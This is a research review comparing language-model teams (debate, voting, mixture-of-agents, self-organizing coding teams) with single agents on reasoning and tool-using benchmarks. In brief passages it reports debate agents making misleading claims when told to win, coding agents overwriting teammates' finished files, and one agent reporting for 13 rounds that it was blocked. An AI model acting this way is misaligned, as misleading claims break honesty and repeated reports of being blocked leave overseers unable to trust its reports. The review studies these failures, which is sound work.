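Communication can add information when agents hold different pieces of evidence that are useful in combination. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a minimal example with three agents. Each privately sees a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of ones is odd. Suppose the flips are 1, 0 and 1, so the correct answer is no. An agent that knows only its own flip has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Two agents that pool their flips, 1 and 0, still have a 50% chance, because the third flip is equally likely to make the total odd or even. If all three share their flips, each agent knows the answer.

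Without messages, the agents would be right only half the time, however often they voted. The example also shows why an agent may struggle to judge which facts are worth sharing. No single flip or pair of flips gives any information about the answer, so testing each fact separately would wrongly suggest that the agents had nothing useful to share.

In a hidden profile, each member's evidence favors the wrong answer, but the group's combined evidence favors the right one. Psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus studied how human groups pool unshared information in 1985, and researchers now give similar problems to language models. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version has four candidates and ten equally important criteria. All five agents see the four criteria that favor a decoy, but each sees only two of the six that favor the right candidate. With a simplified score of one point per criterion,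 each agent sees the decoy ahead by four to two, although the right candidate leads by six to four on the full record. A vote among agents that read their own evidence perfectly would therefore always pick the decoy.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 200 such problems:

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| One call that sees all ten criteria | 92.5% |
| Vote over 5 answers, one from each partial view | 7.7% |
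| Vote over 30 answers from partial views | 1.0% |
| Debate between agents with partial views | 18.2% |
| Same debate, with messages taken from other problems | 24.8% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |

Debate beat the vote of 30, which used almost the same number of tokens, but it did no better than irrelevant messages or a random guess. The agents mostly failed to share their evidence, and mentioned every private criterion in only 6% of the problems. If ten mentions were independent and each happened 62% of the time, all ten would happen less than 1% of the time. The agents also rarely abandoned a wrong answer they shared. When an agent and its four peers all named the decoy, which was the wrong answer, the agent changed its mind 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages came from other problems.

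A small model's failure doesn't show that stronger models would fail. In Chu and colleagues' map game, where each agent also saw only part of the situation, messages did improve the scores. But if one agent can read all ten criteria, the setup in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's first row is hard to beat, and it used only 777 tokens, against more than 23,000 for the debate. Split evidence justifies using a team mainly when an obstacle such as privacy or the volume of text prevents the developer from combining it.

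### When messages make a group worse

Messages can also spread mistakes. Suppose each agent in a group is right with probability $p$, and then all of them read one another's answers. Let $a$ be the probability that this corrects a wrong agent, and $b$ the probability that it misleads a right one. After the round, the right agents are those that stayed right plus those that were wrong and changed:

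$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Subtracting $p$ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

$$p' - p = a - (a+b)\,p$$

Accuracy therefore rises if $p$ is below $a/(a+b)$ and falls if $p$ is above it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls this value the conformity threshold.

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the threshold is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. A group that starts at 0.60 rises to $0.60 \times 0.9 + 0.40 \times 0.3 = 0.66$, while one that starts at 0.90 falls to $0.90 \times 0.9 + 0.10 \times 0.3 = 0.84$. In both groups, a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as a right one. But the second group has nine right agents for every wrong one, so it would gain from talking only if $a$ were more than nine times $b$.

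Further rounds keep lowering the stronger group's accuracy. Each round multiplies a group's distance from the threshold by $1-a-b$, which is 0.6 here. After three rounds, the weaker group's accuracy is about 0.72 and the stronger group's is about 0.78, and both are approaching 0.75. In the long run, a group's accuracy depends on how its members respond to messages, not on how accurate they were at the start.

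The model's one strong assumption is that $a$ and $b$ stay the same however many peers are right. If agents instead always adopted the majority's answer, five independent agents with 0.90 accuracy would reach 0.99, just as in a vote. The predicted decline therefore depends on one wrong peer swaying an agent about as easily as several would. In some of AgentVerse's mathematics runs, an agent did give up the right answer after one wrong criticism. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that teams stop helping on tool-using tasks once a single agent scores above about 45%, but that figure comes from fitting data and not from this formula.

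Counting how often agents correct themselves isn't enough to measure $a$. Suppose the agents ignore the messages and answer again from scratch. In a group with 0.60 accuracy, 60% of the wrong agents would become right and 40% of the right ones would become wrong. The threshold would be 0.60 and accuracy wouldn't change, although the transcripts would contain many apparent corrections. Researchers need a control group that answers again without reading the messages before they can credit the messages for the corrections.

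The accuracy of the average agent can also rise while the team's answer gets worse. Five independent agents at 0.60 reach 0.68 by majority vote. If one round of messages lifts each of them to 0.66 but makes them all agree, the vote is worth only 0.66. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measures this loss of independence with an effective group size,

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

where $K$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. The formula is exact for averaging numbers and only a rough guide for votes.

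An outside check can raise the threshold. Suppose a program tests every proposed change of answer and accepts 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones. In the example, $a$ becomes 0.27 and $b$ becomes 0.01, so the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.96 and the group at 0.90 improves to about 0.92. Even a weaker test would improve the group at this starting accuracy, as long as it accepts 90% of good changes and fewer than 30% of bad ones. A comparison with a single agent is fair only if that agent has the same test.

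Teams can also mix models that make different mistakes, which lowers the error correlation $\rho$. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the errors became less correlated, but voting improved by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Teams as distributed computers

The arguments so far concern whether a team's answer is right. Engineers who build distributed computer systems also ask how much faster a job gets done when many computers share it. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies their theory to agents, which, like networked computers, have to divide the work, wait for one another, keep their copies of shared files consistent and cope when one of them fails. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, and the figures below come from its March preprint.

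Their main tool is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl set out for computers in 1967. *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* notes that it applies to any activity that people or machines can partly do in parallel. If $f$ is the share of the work that can run in parallel and $n$ is the number of workers, the speed-up is

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

Suppose a job has 20 one-minute pieces, of which ten must be done one after another and ten can be done in parallel. One agent needs 20 minutes. By Amdahl's law, five agents need 10 minutes for the sequential half and 2 for the rest, which makes them 1.67 times as fast. Even unlimited agents would need 10 minutes for the sequential half, so the speed-up can never exceed 2. If 95% of the work could run in parallel, the limit would be 20.

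The theory predicts a trade-off in how a team is organized. A central coordinator keeps the agents' views of the work consistent, but it can become a bottleneck, and the whole team stops if it fails. Agents that organize themselves can work around a slow or broken member, but they spend effort negotiating and may duplicate or overwrite each other's work. The number of possible conversations also grows faster when every pair can talk. Five workers need five links to a coordinator but ten to connect every pair, and 20 workers need 20 links or 190.

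### Tests on coding teams

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested these predictions with teams of one to five agents, all running on the same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each team wrote 20 short Python functions for a mathematics library, a sales-data pipeline or a drawing tool. The researchers fixed in advance which functions depended on which. Two functions formed a chain in the parallel version, ten in the mixed version and 16 in the serial version. The researchers ran each combination five times.

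In the first experiment, a program assigned every function before work began. Speed-ups followed the predicted order, with parallel tasks gaining most and serial ones almost nothing. On the parallel tasks, teams reached a speed-up of 2.19, significantly below what Amdahl's law predicts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash caused most of the shortfall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, taken alone, didn't differ significantly from the prediction.

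Mieczkowski and colleagues describe Amdahl's law as a clear bound on these gains, but it isn't a strict one for this experiment. The law assumes that nobody else can work while the sequential part is under way. Here one agent took the whole chain while its teammates wrote the independent functions. If all functions take equal time, the best possible schedule is faster:

| Task version | Functions in the chain | Amdahl's law, 5 agents | Best schedule, 5 agents |
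|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 2 of 20 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Serial | 16 of 20 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The predicted order is the same in both columns, so that finding stands. But the parallel teams fell further short of what was possible than the comparison with Amdahl's law suggests.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and talked to each other. Their median speed-up was 0.88, so the typical self-organizing team was slower than one agent. The median for teams with assigned work was 1.36. Amdahl's law can't produce a slowdown, because its speed-up never drops below 1. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave two other laws for future work. Gunther's law allows extra workers to slow a job down through contention and coordination, and Gustafson's covers jobs that grow with the number of workers.

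The transcripts explain much of the slowdown. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced files that a teammate had finished, and started writing functions before the functions they depended on existed. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to three decimal places while another planned to round to two. Self-organizing teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the others. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything. One Claude agent reported in the same words for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked.

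Self-organizing teams handled slow members better, as the theory predicts, because other agents could pick up a lagging agent's unfinished work. The median wait for the slowest agent in a round was 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments. That saving was far too small to make up for the conflicts.

The experiment is a limited test of centralized teams because its coordinator was a program that already knew every dependency and cost nothing to run. An orchestrator that is itself a language model has to work out the plan and may get it wrong, and each message it sends adds to the cost. The predicted weaknesses of a central coordinator, the bottleneck and the single point of failure, therefore had little chance to appear. The handling of failed runs also favored the self-organizing teams. When a run hit the limit on rounds, the researchers repeated it up to twice and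 left it out if it still failed. All 91 repeats were for self-organizing teams, 60 of them with GPT-5.2.

Extra speed also required more tokens. On serial tasks with assigned work, teams used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. Among self-organizing teams, token use grew with the number of agents, but speed did not.

One agent could have done the work alone, since each function came with a full specification and a set of tests. Agents reported their own functions as complete, and the program didn't check that the tests passed. The experiments measure how quickly teams finish such work. They don't show whether a team can solve problems that one agent can't, which is what the framework builders had mostly claimed.

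## Debate and voting on reasoning questions at equal cost

Teams and single agents are easiest to compare on questions with one checkable answer, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, because these questions need no tools or files and a program can count the votes. Most of the experiments test debate, while others test mixture-of-agents, in which each layer of models rewrites the previous layer's answers.

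### How a debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described a procedure that many later studies built on. Several copies of one model first answer the question separately. Each copy then receives the others' full answers and updates its own, for one or more rounds. If the copies still disagree at the end, a majority vote usually decides.

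In one printed example, two agents must count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent sets up its equation wrongly, tries some values and arrives at 225. The second finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After reading that answer, the first agent corrects the rubies but still miscounts the emeralds and gets 560. It accepts 595 only after another exchange.

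Du and colleagues ran three copies of an early GPT-3.5 for two rounds, counting the separate answers as the first round. These are the percentages correct on 100 questions of each kind:

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One answer, then self-criticism | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 |

Debate beat the vote by four questions in school mathematics, which is about the margin of error, and by 13 points in arithmetic, which is harder to dismiss. Neither comparison used equal compute, because the vote took three model calls and debate took six, and the debating agents also read each other's answers in the second round.

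Du and colleagues did not include voting in their tests of factual accuracy because they considered those answers hard to compare. But one of the tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where votes are easy to count. Debate scored 71.1% on it, against 63.9% for a single answer, and voting might have produced part of that gain.

A vote can only choose among answers the agents have already given, but debate sometimes produced a correct answer that no agent had given at first. In one problem, ChatGPT and Google's Bard had to work out how long an interrupted download takes. ChatGPT said 120 minutes and Bard said 100. After reading Bard's wrong answer, ChatGPT redid the calculation and got the correct answer, 160. Other debates ended with every agent confidently affirming the same wrong answer.

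### How a mixture-of-agents works

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges models in layers. The models in the first layer answer a request separately. Each model in the next layer receives the request and all of those answers, with instructions to judge them critically and write a single better one. One model, the aggregator, writes the final answer. The main version had six different open models in each of two layers, followed by Qwen1.5 110B as the aggregator.

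When asked about the song "Smooth", one model replied that Rob Thomas recorded it with Santana, and another that it spent 12 weeks at number one. The aggregator's answer included both facts.

The mixture's main result is on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday requests. A GPT-4 model chooses between the system's answer and a stored one from an earlier GPT-4, and the win rate is corrected because judges tend to favor long answers. With the correction, the mixture won 65.1% of comparisons and GPT-4o won 57.5%. Without it, the mixture won 59.8%, while WizardLM, one of its six members, won 62.3% by itself.

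Wang and colleagues also tested smaller versions to see where the gain came from. The score was 47.8% when the aggregator worked from one proposed answer, 56.7% with six proposals from the same Qwen model, and 61.3% with six from different models. They concluded that diversity helps. But in another of their tests, WizardLM supplied all the proposals and the score was 63.8%, so a well-chosen single model did at least as well as the mixture.

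### Counting the tokens

Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and an answer takes 300, so one sample uses 400. If five agents each answer in two rounds, their ten calls use 4,000 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads four 300-token answers, which adds 6,000 tokens across the five agents. The debate uses 10,000 tokens in total, as many as 25 single samples.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for the cost of a debate is $k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$, here with $K = 5$, $T = 2$ and $r = 300/400 = 0.75$.

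The cost of debate rises quickly with the number of rounds. With the same five agents, five rounds cost as much as 85 samples, or about 212 if every agent rereads all the answers from every earlier round. By the same accounting, the three-layer mixture makes 13 calls and reads 42 answers, so it costs about as much as 45 samples.

The formula gives equal weight to tokens read and tokens written, although providers usually charge more for written ones. The two-round debate writes only as many tokens as ten samples, so a fair voting baseline for it would use between 10 and 25 samples.

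### Re-tests with stronger baselines

Within months, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) found in *Should we be going MAD?* that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency or other ways of combining separate answers. Debate was also more sensitive to its settings, but when they tuned how readily the agents agreed with each other, some forms of debate outscored every other method in the study.

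In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) scored seven reasoning strategies by the queries and tokens they used. They concluded that the models of the time mostly couldn't judge their own answers, which many strategies depend on. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that one agent with a strong prompt almost matched the best discussion between agents.

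Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five published systems, including Du and colleagues' debate and AgentVerse, on nine benchmarks with four models, running each combination three times. Each system made about six model calls per question. The table shows results for four of the benchmarks with GPT-4o mini.

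| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3 | 58.1 | 91.1 | 71.7 |
| Chain of thought | 80.7 | 62.8 | 93.6 | 72.9 |
| Vote over chains of thought | 82.1 | 66.3 | 95.7 | 74.0 |
| Debate | 74.7 | 62.8 | 94.9 | 75.4 |
| Multi-Persona (two opponents and a judge) | 75.5 | 60.5 | 90.9 | 51.9 |
| AgentVerse | 80.4 | 62.1 | 92.7 | 64.5 |

With GPT-4o mini, the five systems beat a direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, which agrees with the original papers. Against chain of thought, none of them won more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The vote usually did best of all. Debate still had an edge in some mathematics, where it beat the vote on MATH by 1.4 points. (Zhang and colleagues' text has debate below chain of thought on all nine benchmarks with this model, but their own table puts it ahead on GSM8K and MATH.)

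Adding agents or rounds rarely changed the result. Zhang and colleagues also compared each system's answers with the direct answers. Multi-Persona, ChatEval and AgentVerse corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones. Debate and the fifth system, Exchange-of-Thought, changed fewer answers in either direction.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated voting from discussion by scoring the agents' vote before and after they talked. They used five agents, two small models and seven benchmarks.

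| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Vote over the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed these results. Debate makes more calls than the label "two rounds" suggests, because Choi and colleagues number the separate answers as round zero. A two-round debate therefore makes 15 calls, while the vote uses only the first five.

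The simple arithmetic benchmark had a large effect on the averages, with Qwen's vote scoring 99% and its two-round debate 76%. Without arithmetic, the two methods tie at about 73% for Qwen, and the vote leads by 2.5 points for Llama. Debate did slightly better than the vote on some benchmarks, such as commonsense questions for Qwen. The results are strong evidence that, for these models, debate wasn't worth the compute it used, and weaker evidence that it lowered accuracy outside arithmetic.

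Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a tally of support for every answer and adds one whenever a peer gives that answer. Suppose every agent's tally stands at 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. Each peer then gives the right answer with probability 0.6, so new support arrives in the same proportion on average, and the agent's expected belief doesn't change, which makes the belief a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents did stay nearly flat from round to round.

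In theory, then, a debate improves accuracy only if agents are more easily persuaded by right answers than by wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by preventing any agent that reached the right answer from changing it, which raised Qwen's average accuracy to about 83%. That requires knowing the answer, so they also tried having agents keep or adopt the majority's view. This beat ordinary debate, but at about 76% it was slightly less accurate than the plain vote.

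The pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 75.7% on GSM8K with one answer, 94.3% with the vote and at most 94.0% with debate. Giving the agents different professions helped on medical questions, where debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. With the same approach on GSM8K, two rounds of debate scored 80.3%, compared with 93.7% for the vote.

### Equal thinking tokens

A vote usually uses far less compute than the debate it is compared with. Tran and Kiela instead set an equal limit on thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and the final answer. They tested Qwen3 30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue.

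The single agent got the whole budget for one call, while each team divided the same budget among its members. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into ordered steps, and each worker passed its result to the next. In the subtask team, workers solved separate parts at the same time. A third team gave the whole question to a solver, a fact extractor, a skeptic and a second solver. In a fourth, two agents debated. The last team was an ensemble, in which a judge picked the best of several separate answers. The table gives the average percentage correct over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

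| Thinking-token limit | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtasks | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 38.3 | 39.9 |
| Roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 42.0 |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens on, the single agent has the best average, but its lead over debate shrinks from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to less than 1 at 10,000.

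The budget is only an upper limit, so the shrinking lead doesn't reflect differences in how many tokens each system used. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, the single agent used an average of 1,307 and scored 26.3%. The ensemble scored the same with 5,571, and debate scored 24.0% with 4,061. The limit also excludes the tokens that agents use to read each other's messages, which favors the teams.

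Debate did best with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where it beat the ordinary single agent at every budget. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent scored 41.9%. Asking the single agent to identify ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so the prompt accounted for much of the gap. Gemini's token counts are also uncertain. Google describes the thinking budget as a guide, and in one test the reported count was almost five times the length of the reasoning visible to Tran and Kiela.

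The result also held for another version of the model. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team.

Tran and Kiela also looked at why the two systems failed on different questions. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124, and only the sequential team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. This sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed, but it also led the team away from what the question asked.

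### Damaged reasoning

In theory, a team could outperform a single agent that uses its context poorly. To test this, Tran and Kiela let Qwen3 write up to 1,000 thinking tokens, damaged that text but not the question, and then had the model answer using the damaged text.

| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3 | 21.7 |
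| 50% replaced | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% replaced | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team outscored the single agent only when most of the text had been randomly replaced or masked. The team's score barely changed, while the single agent's fell by as much as six points. A likely reason is that each worker passes its conclusion to the next in a separate message, which is not corrupted.

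The test indirectly represents the situation developers care about, in which one agent overlooks facts in a long document. The version with added irrelevant sentences comes closest to that situation, and the single agent kept its lead even then.

### An audit of nine studies

Each of these studies equalized a different resource between teams and single agents. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared nine of the studies, including those by Smit, Zhang, Choi, Tran and Kiela, and their colleagues, and extracted 516 team configurations from them.

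Five of the studies reported both a single pass and a baseline with several samples. The team beat the single pass in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them (43%) the gain disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 gains had been clearly larger than chance variation.

Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than sampled or resource-matched baselines, and did no better than the baseline in 74% of comparisons. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines and 1.2 against resource-matched ones. One study found a 2-point gain, but its results came from published cost curves, and costs were not matched for each question.

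These averages don't measure how often teams help across the literature. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a search protocol, and six of the nine studies set out to question claims for teams. Zhang and colleagues supply 180 of the 516 configurations. All eight studies with sampled or matched baselines had negative averages only because the audit counts Tran and Kiela's sequential arrangement as a team. By the audit's own definitions, that arrangement is closer to one long chain of reasoning, and leaving it out moves their study's average from −0.7 to +0.2 points.

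Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds. The baseline was a curve showing how accurate a vote becomes with more samples, and so more tokens.

| Method | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Same debate, with messages taken from other questions | 55.0% | About 20,000 |

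Debate scored 1.5 points below the curve, with an interval for the difference from −6.5 to +3.5, so the test rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one. Replacing the messages with irrelevant ones lowered debate's score by less than 2 points. A two-layer mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below the curve, with an interval that excludes zero.

Debate also made the agents overconfident as a group. After debating, all five agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate samples. Stopping after the first round and voting would have saved 78% of the tokens and lowered the score by 0.8 points.

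On the other new test, the hidden-profile task, Llama's debates did worse than random guessing. In a small extra run, DeepSeek-R1 14B solved all 50 problems when a single call had all the information, but none when agents with partial information had to debate. It had put 94% of its text into private reasoning that the other agents couldn't read.

Both tests used small models, far weaker than those available in late 2026. They show that the benefits of debate don't always justify the extra computation, but they don't show how the best current models would do on the same questions.

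### Generating ideas

Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, gave one agent and a team identical prompts for creative tasks and found that the single agent's ideas differed more in meaning. This counts against the argument, often made for teams, that several agents will explore more widely than one. Parallel agents tended to produce overlapping ideas because they couldn't see each other's work, whereas one agent could read its earlier ideas and avoid repeating them. Asking for several ideas in a single response gave the most variety, without making the ideas less logical.

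Adding agents doesn't reliably fix this. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared systems of one, three, five and ten agents. The larger systems used more varied words but didn't consistently produce more varied ideas. Removing the agents' memory made the ideas more alike, which fits Cui and colleagues' explanation.

Independent samples therefore help with voting, because a vote works best when the samples make unrelated mistakes. They are less useful for collecting ideas, where each new idea should take account of the others.

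### What defenders of debate reply

One reply is that the negative results mostly come from debates between copies of the same model, which tend to make the same mistakes. In a trial by Du and colleagues, Bard solved 11 of 20 mathematics problems, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two together solved 17. In Zhang and colleagues' mixed debates, each agent used GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random. These debates averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for debates using only GPT-4o mini and 69.9% for those using only Llama.

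That is a gain over other debates, but Zhang and colleagues' single-agent baseline was the average of the two models, 72.5%. A developer with access to both would use the better one. Based on the scores in their tables, GPT-4o mini with chain of thought averages 77.0%, slightly more than the mixed debate. On the seven benchmarks where voting applies, a vote among GPT-4o mini's answers averages 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the mixed debate. A vote across both models would be an even fairer baseline.

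Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to its rules. Agents told to win an argument make misleading claims, and agents told to agree drop useful objections too early. Their cooperative format, which rewards informative, truthful messages, consistently beat earlier formats at finding errors when the two agents were different models. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), cooperative debate likewise did better than adversarial debate. Standard debate also beat direct answers and chain of thought on most of the benchmark's datasets, but neither baseline uses voting.

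A program can't easily count votes among essays or summaries, so the natural baseline for open-ended work is to sample several answers and have one more call read them all and write the final version. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats this as the smallest system with communication, and suggests comparing debates with it using the same number of tokens. The mixture-of-agents results suggest that most of the gain comes from this step. Wang and colleagues found that the first round of combining gave the largest improvement, and that writing a new answer beat picking the best existing one. Further debate may add little. When Choi and colleagues had agents debate summaries of news articles, the scores hardly changed from round to round.

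Defenders also argue that researchers have tested poor versions of debate. Du and colleagues got better results from prompts that made agents more stubborn, and raised their MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2% by giving the agents different personas. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that most used the same narrow design, in which every agent reads all the others' full answers and a vote decides. Researchers had adopted it by convention, without systematic comparison, so the negative results may be weak evidence about other designs.

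Searching for a better team design adds to the cost, and it can produce gains by luck. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a researcher who tries 20 team designs, none truly better than a single agent, and reports the best. Choosing and testing the design on the same questions produced a false gain 24.6% of the time. Choosing on one set of questions and testing on another cut this to 2.0%.

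## Controlled comparisons of single agents and teams on tool-using tasks

A program can count agents' votes when each answer is a number or a letter. Counting is much harder when agents search the web, edit files or move objects, because every run leaves a different history and often a different end state. The natural baseline for such tasks is one agent with the same tools and budget as the team. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) compares teams with that baseline across six benchmarks.

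### The 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues compared five architectures: a single agent and independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. They ran nine models with each architecture on four benchmarks, for 180 configurations. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 before the work on the two coding benchmarks, so only the other eight models ran there, adding 80 configurations. Those eight were Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, three sizes of GPT-5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, all of which have since been replaced.

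Finance Agent has 50 questions typical of a junior analyst's work, each taking an expert 15 to 30 minutes. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers are spread over several websites. Workbench tests office tasks, such as managing calendars and customer records, with 16 tools. Plancraft is the Minecraft crafting benchmark. The comparison used 100 tasks from each of these last three, but only 20 each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench because they are expensive to run. Every architecture got the same tools and task prompts.

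These are the average percentages of tasks solved. A few are conversions from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues print.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 | 60 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 | – |
| Workbench | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 | 62 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 | 51 |
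| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 35 | 28 | 32 | 29 |
| Plancraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 | 35 |

Teams gained a lot in finance and lost a lot in Plancraft. On the other benchmarks, the best team scored within four points of the single agent. Overall, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%.

Finance and Plancraft differ in how well the work can be divided among agents. In one finance run, the single agent searched the web for news of a merger, searched company filings, and then followed leads one after another for five more turns, covering little of the subject. In the centralized team, one worker took news and regulation, another took filings and a third took the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. None of the three workers needed the others' results to start.

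In Plancraft, a single agent crafted a diorite wall in three turns, each depending on the one before. The centralized team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, which takes a single call, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third worker did necessary work, and the team then had to pass messages about a task that one agent would have finished.

Little of that gain depends on communication. The independent team's agents never exchange messages, yet the team gained about 20 points on the finance benchmark, compared with 28 for the centralized team. Some of those 20 points may come from the scoring, since three joined answers have more chances than one to cover the items in each question's rubric. Joining outputs doesn't help when a task has one correct end state, and the independent team was the worst of the five on four of the other five benchmarks.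 Its low scores are not evidence against voting among separate agents, because this team doesn't vote.

### How equal the budgets were

According to the main text, teams and single agents had the same maximum number of iterations and the same total number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. The appendix gives different iteration limits. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations. A centralized team could run five rounds in which each of three workers took up to three iterations, for a total of 45, not counting the orchestrator. A decentralized team could take 27.

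The centralized team took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. The paper reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralized team. Their success rates were almost identical, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. By the same arithmetic, the hybrid team used nearly five times as many as the single agent.

The imbalance weakens the finance result. A question that takes an expert half an hour may need more than 10 iterations, so some of the team's gain could come from searching more. Kim and colleagues did not run the fair comparison, a single agent with 45 iterations. On Plancraft, teams lost 22 to 40 points despite doing more work, so matching the amount of work more closely would be unlikely to reverse that result.

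### The 45% threshold

The best-known claim in the paper is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. It comes from an equation with 20 parameters that Kim and colleagues fitted to all 260 scores. The equation predicts a score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of how a team coordinates. Two of its terms produce the threshold. If $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, and $n$ is the number of agents, the two terms add up to

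$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P)\,\log(1+n)$$

The bracket is positive when $P$ is below $0.040/0.236 = 0.17$, so adding agents raises the predicted score. Above that value, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%, adding agents lowers it.

The location of that threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

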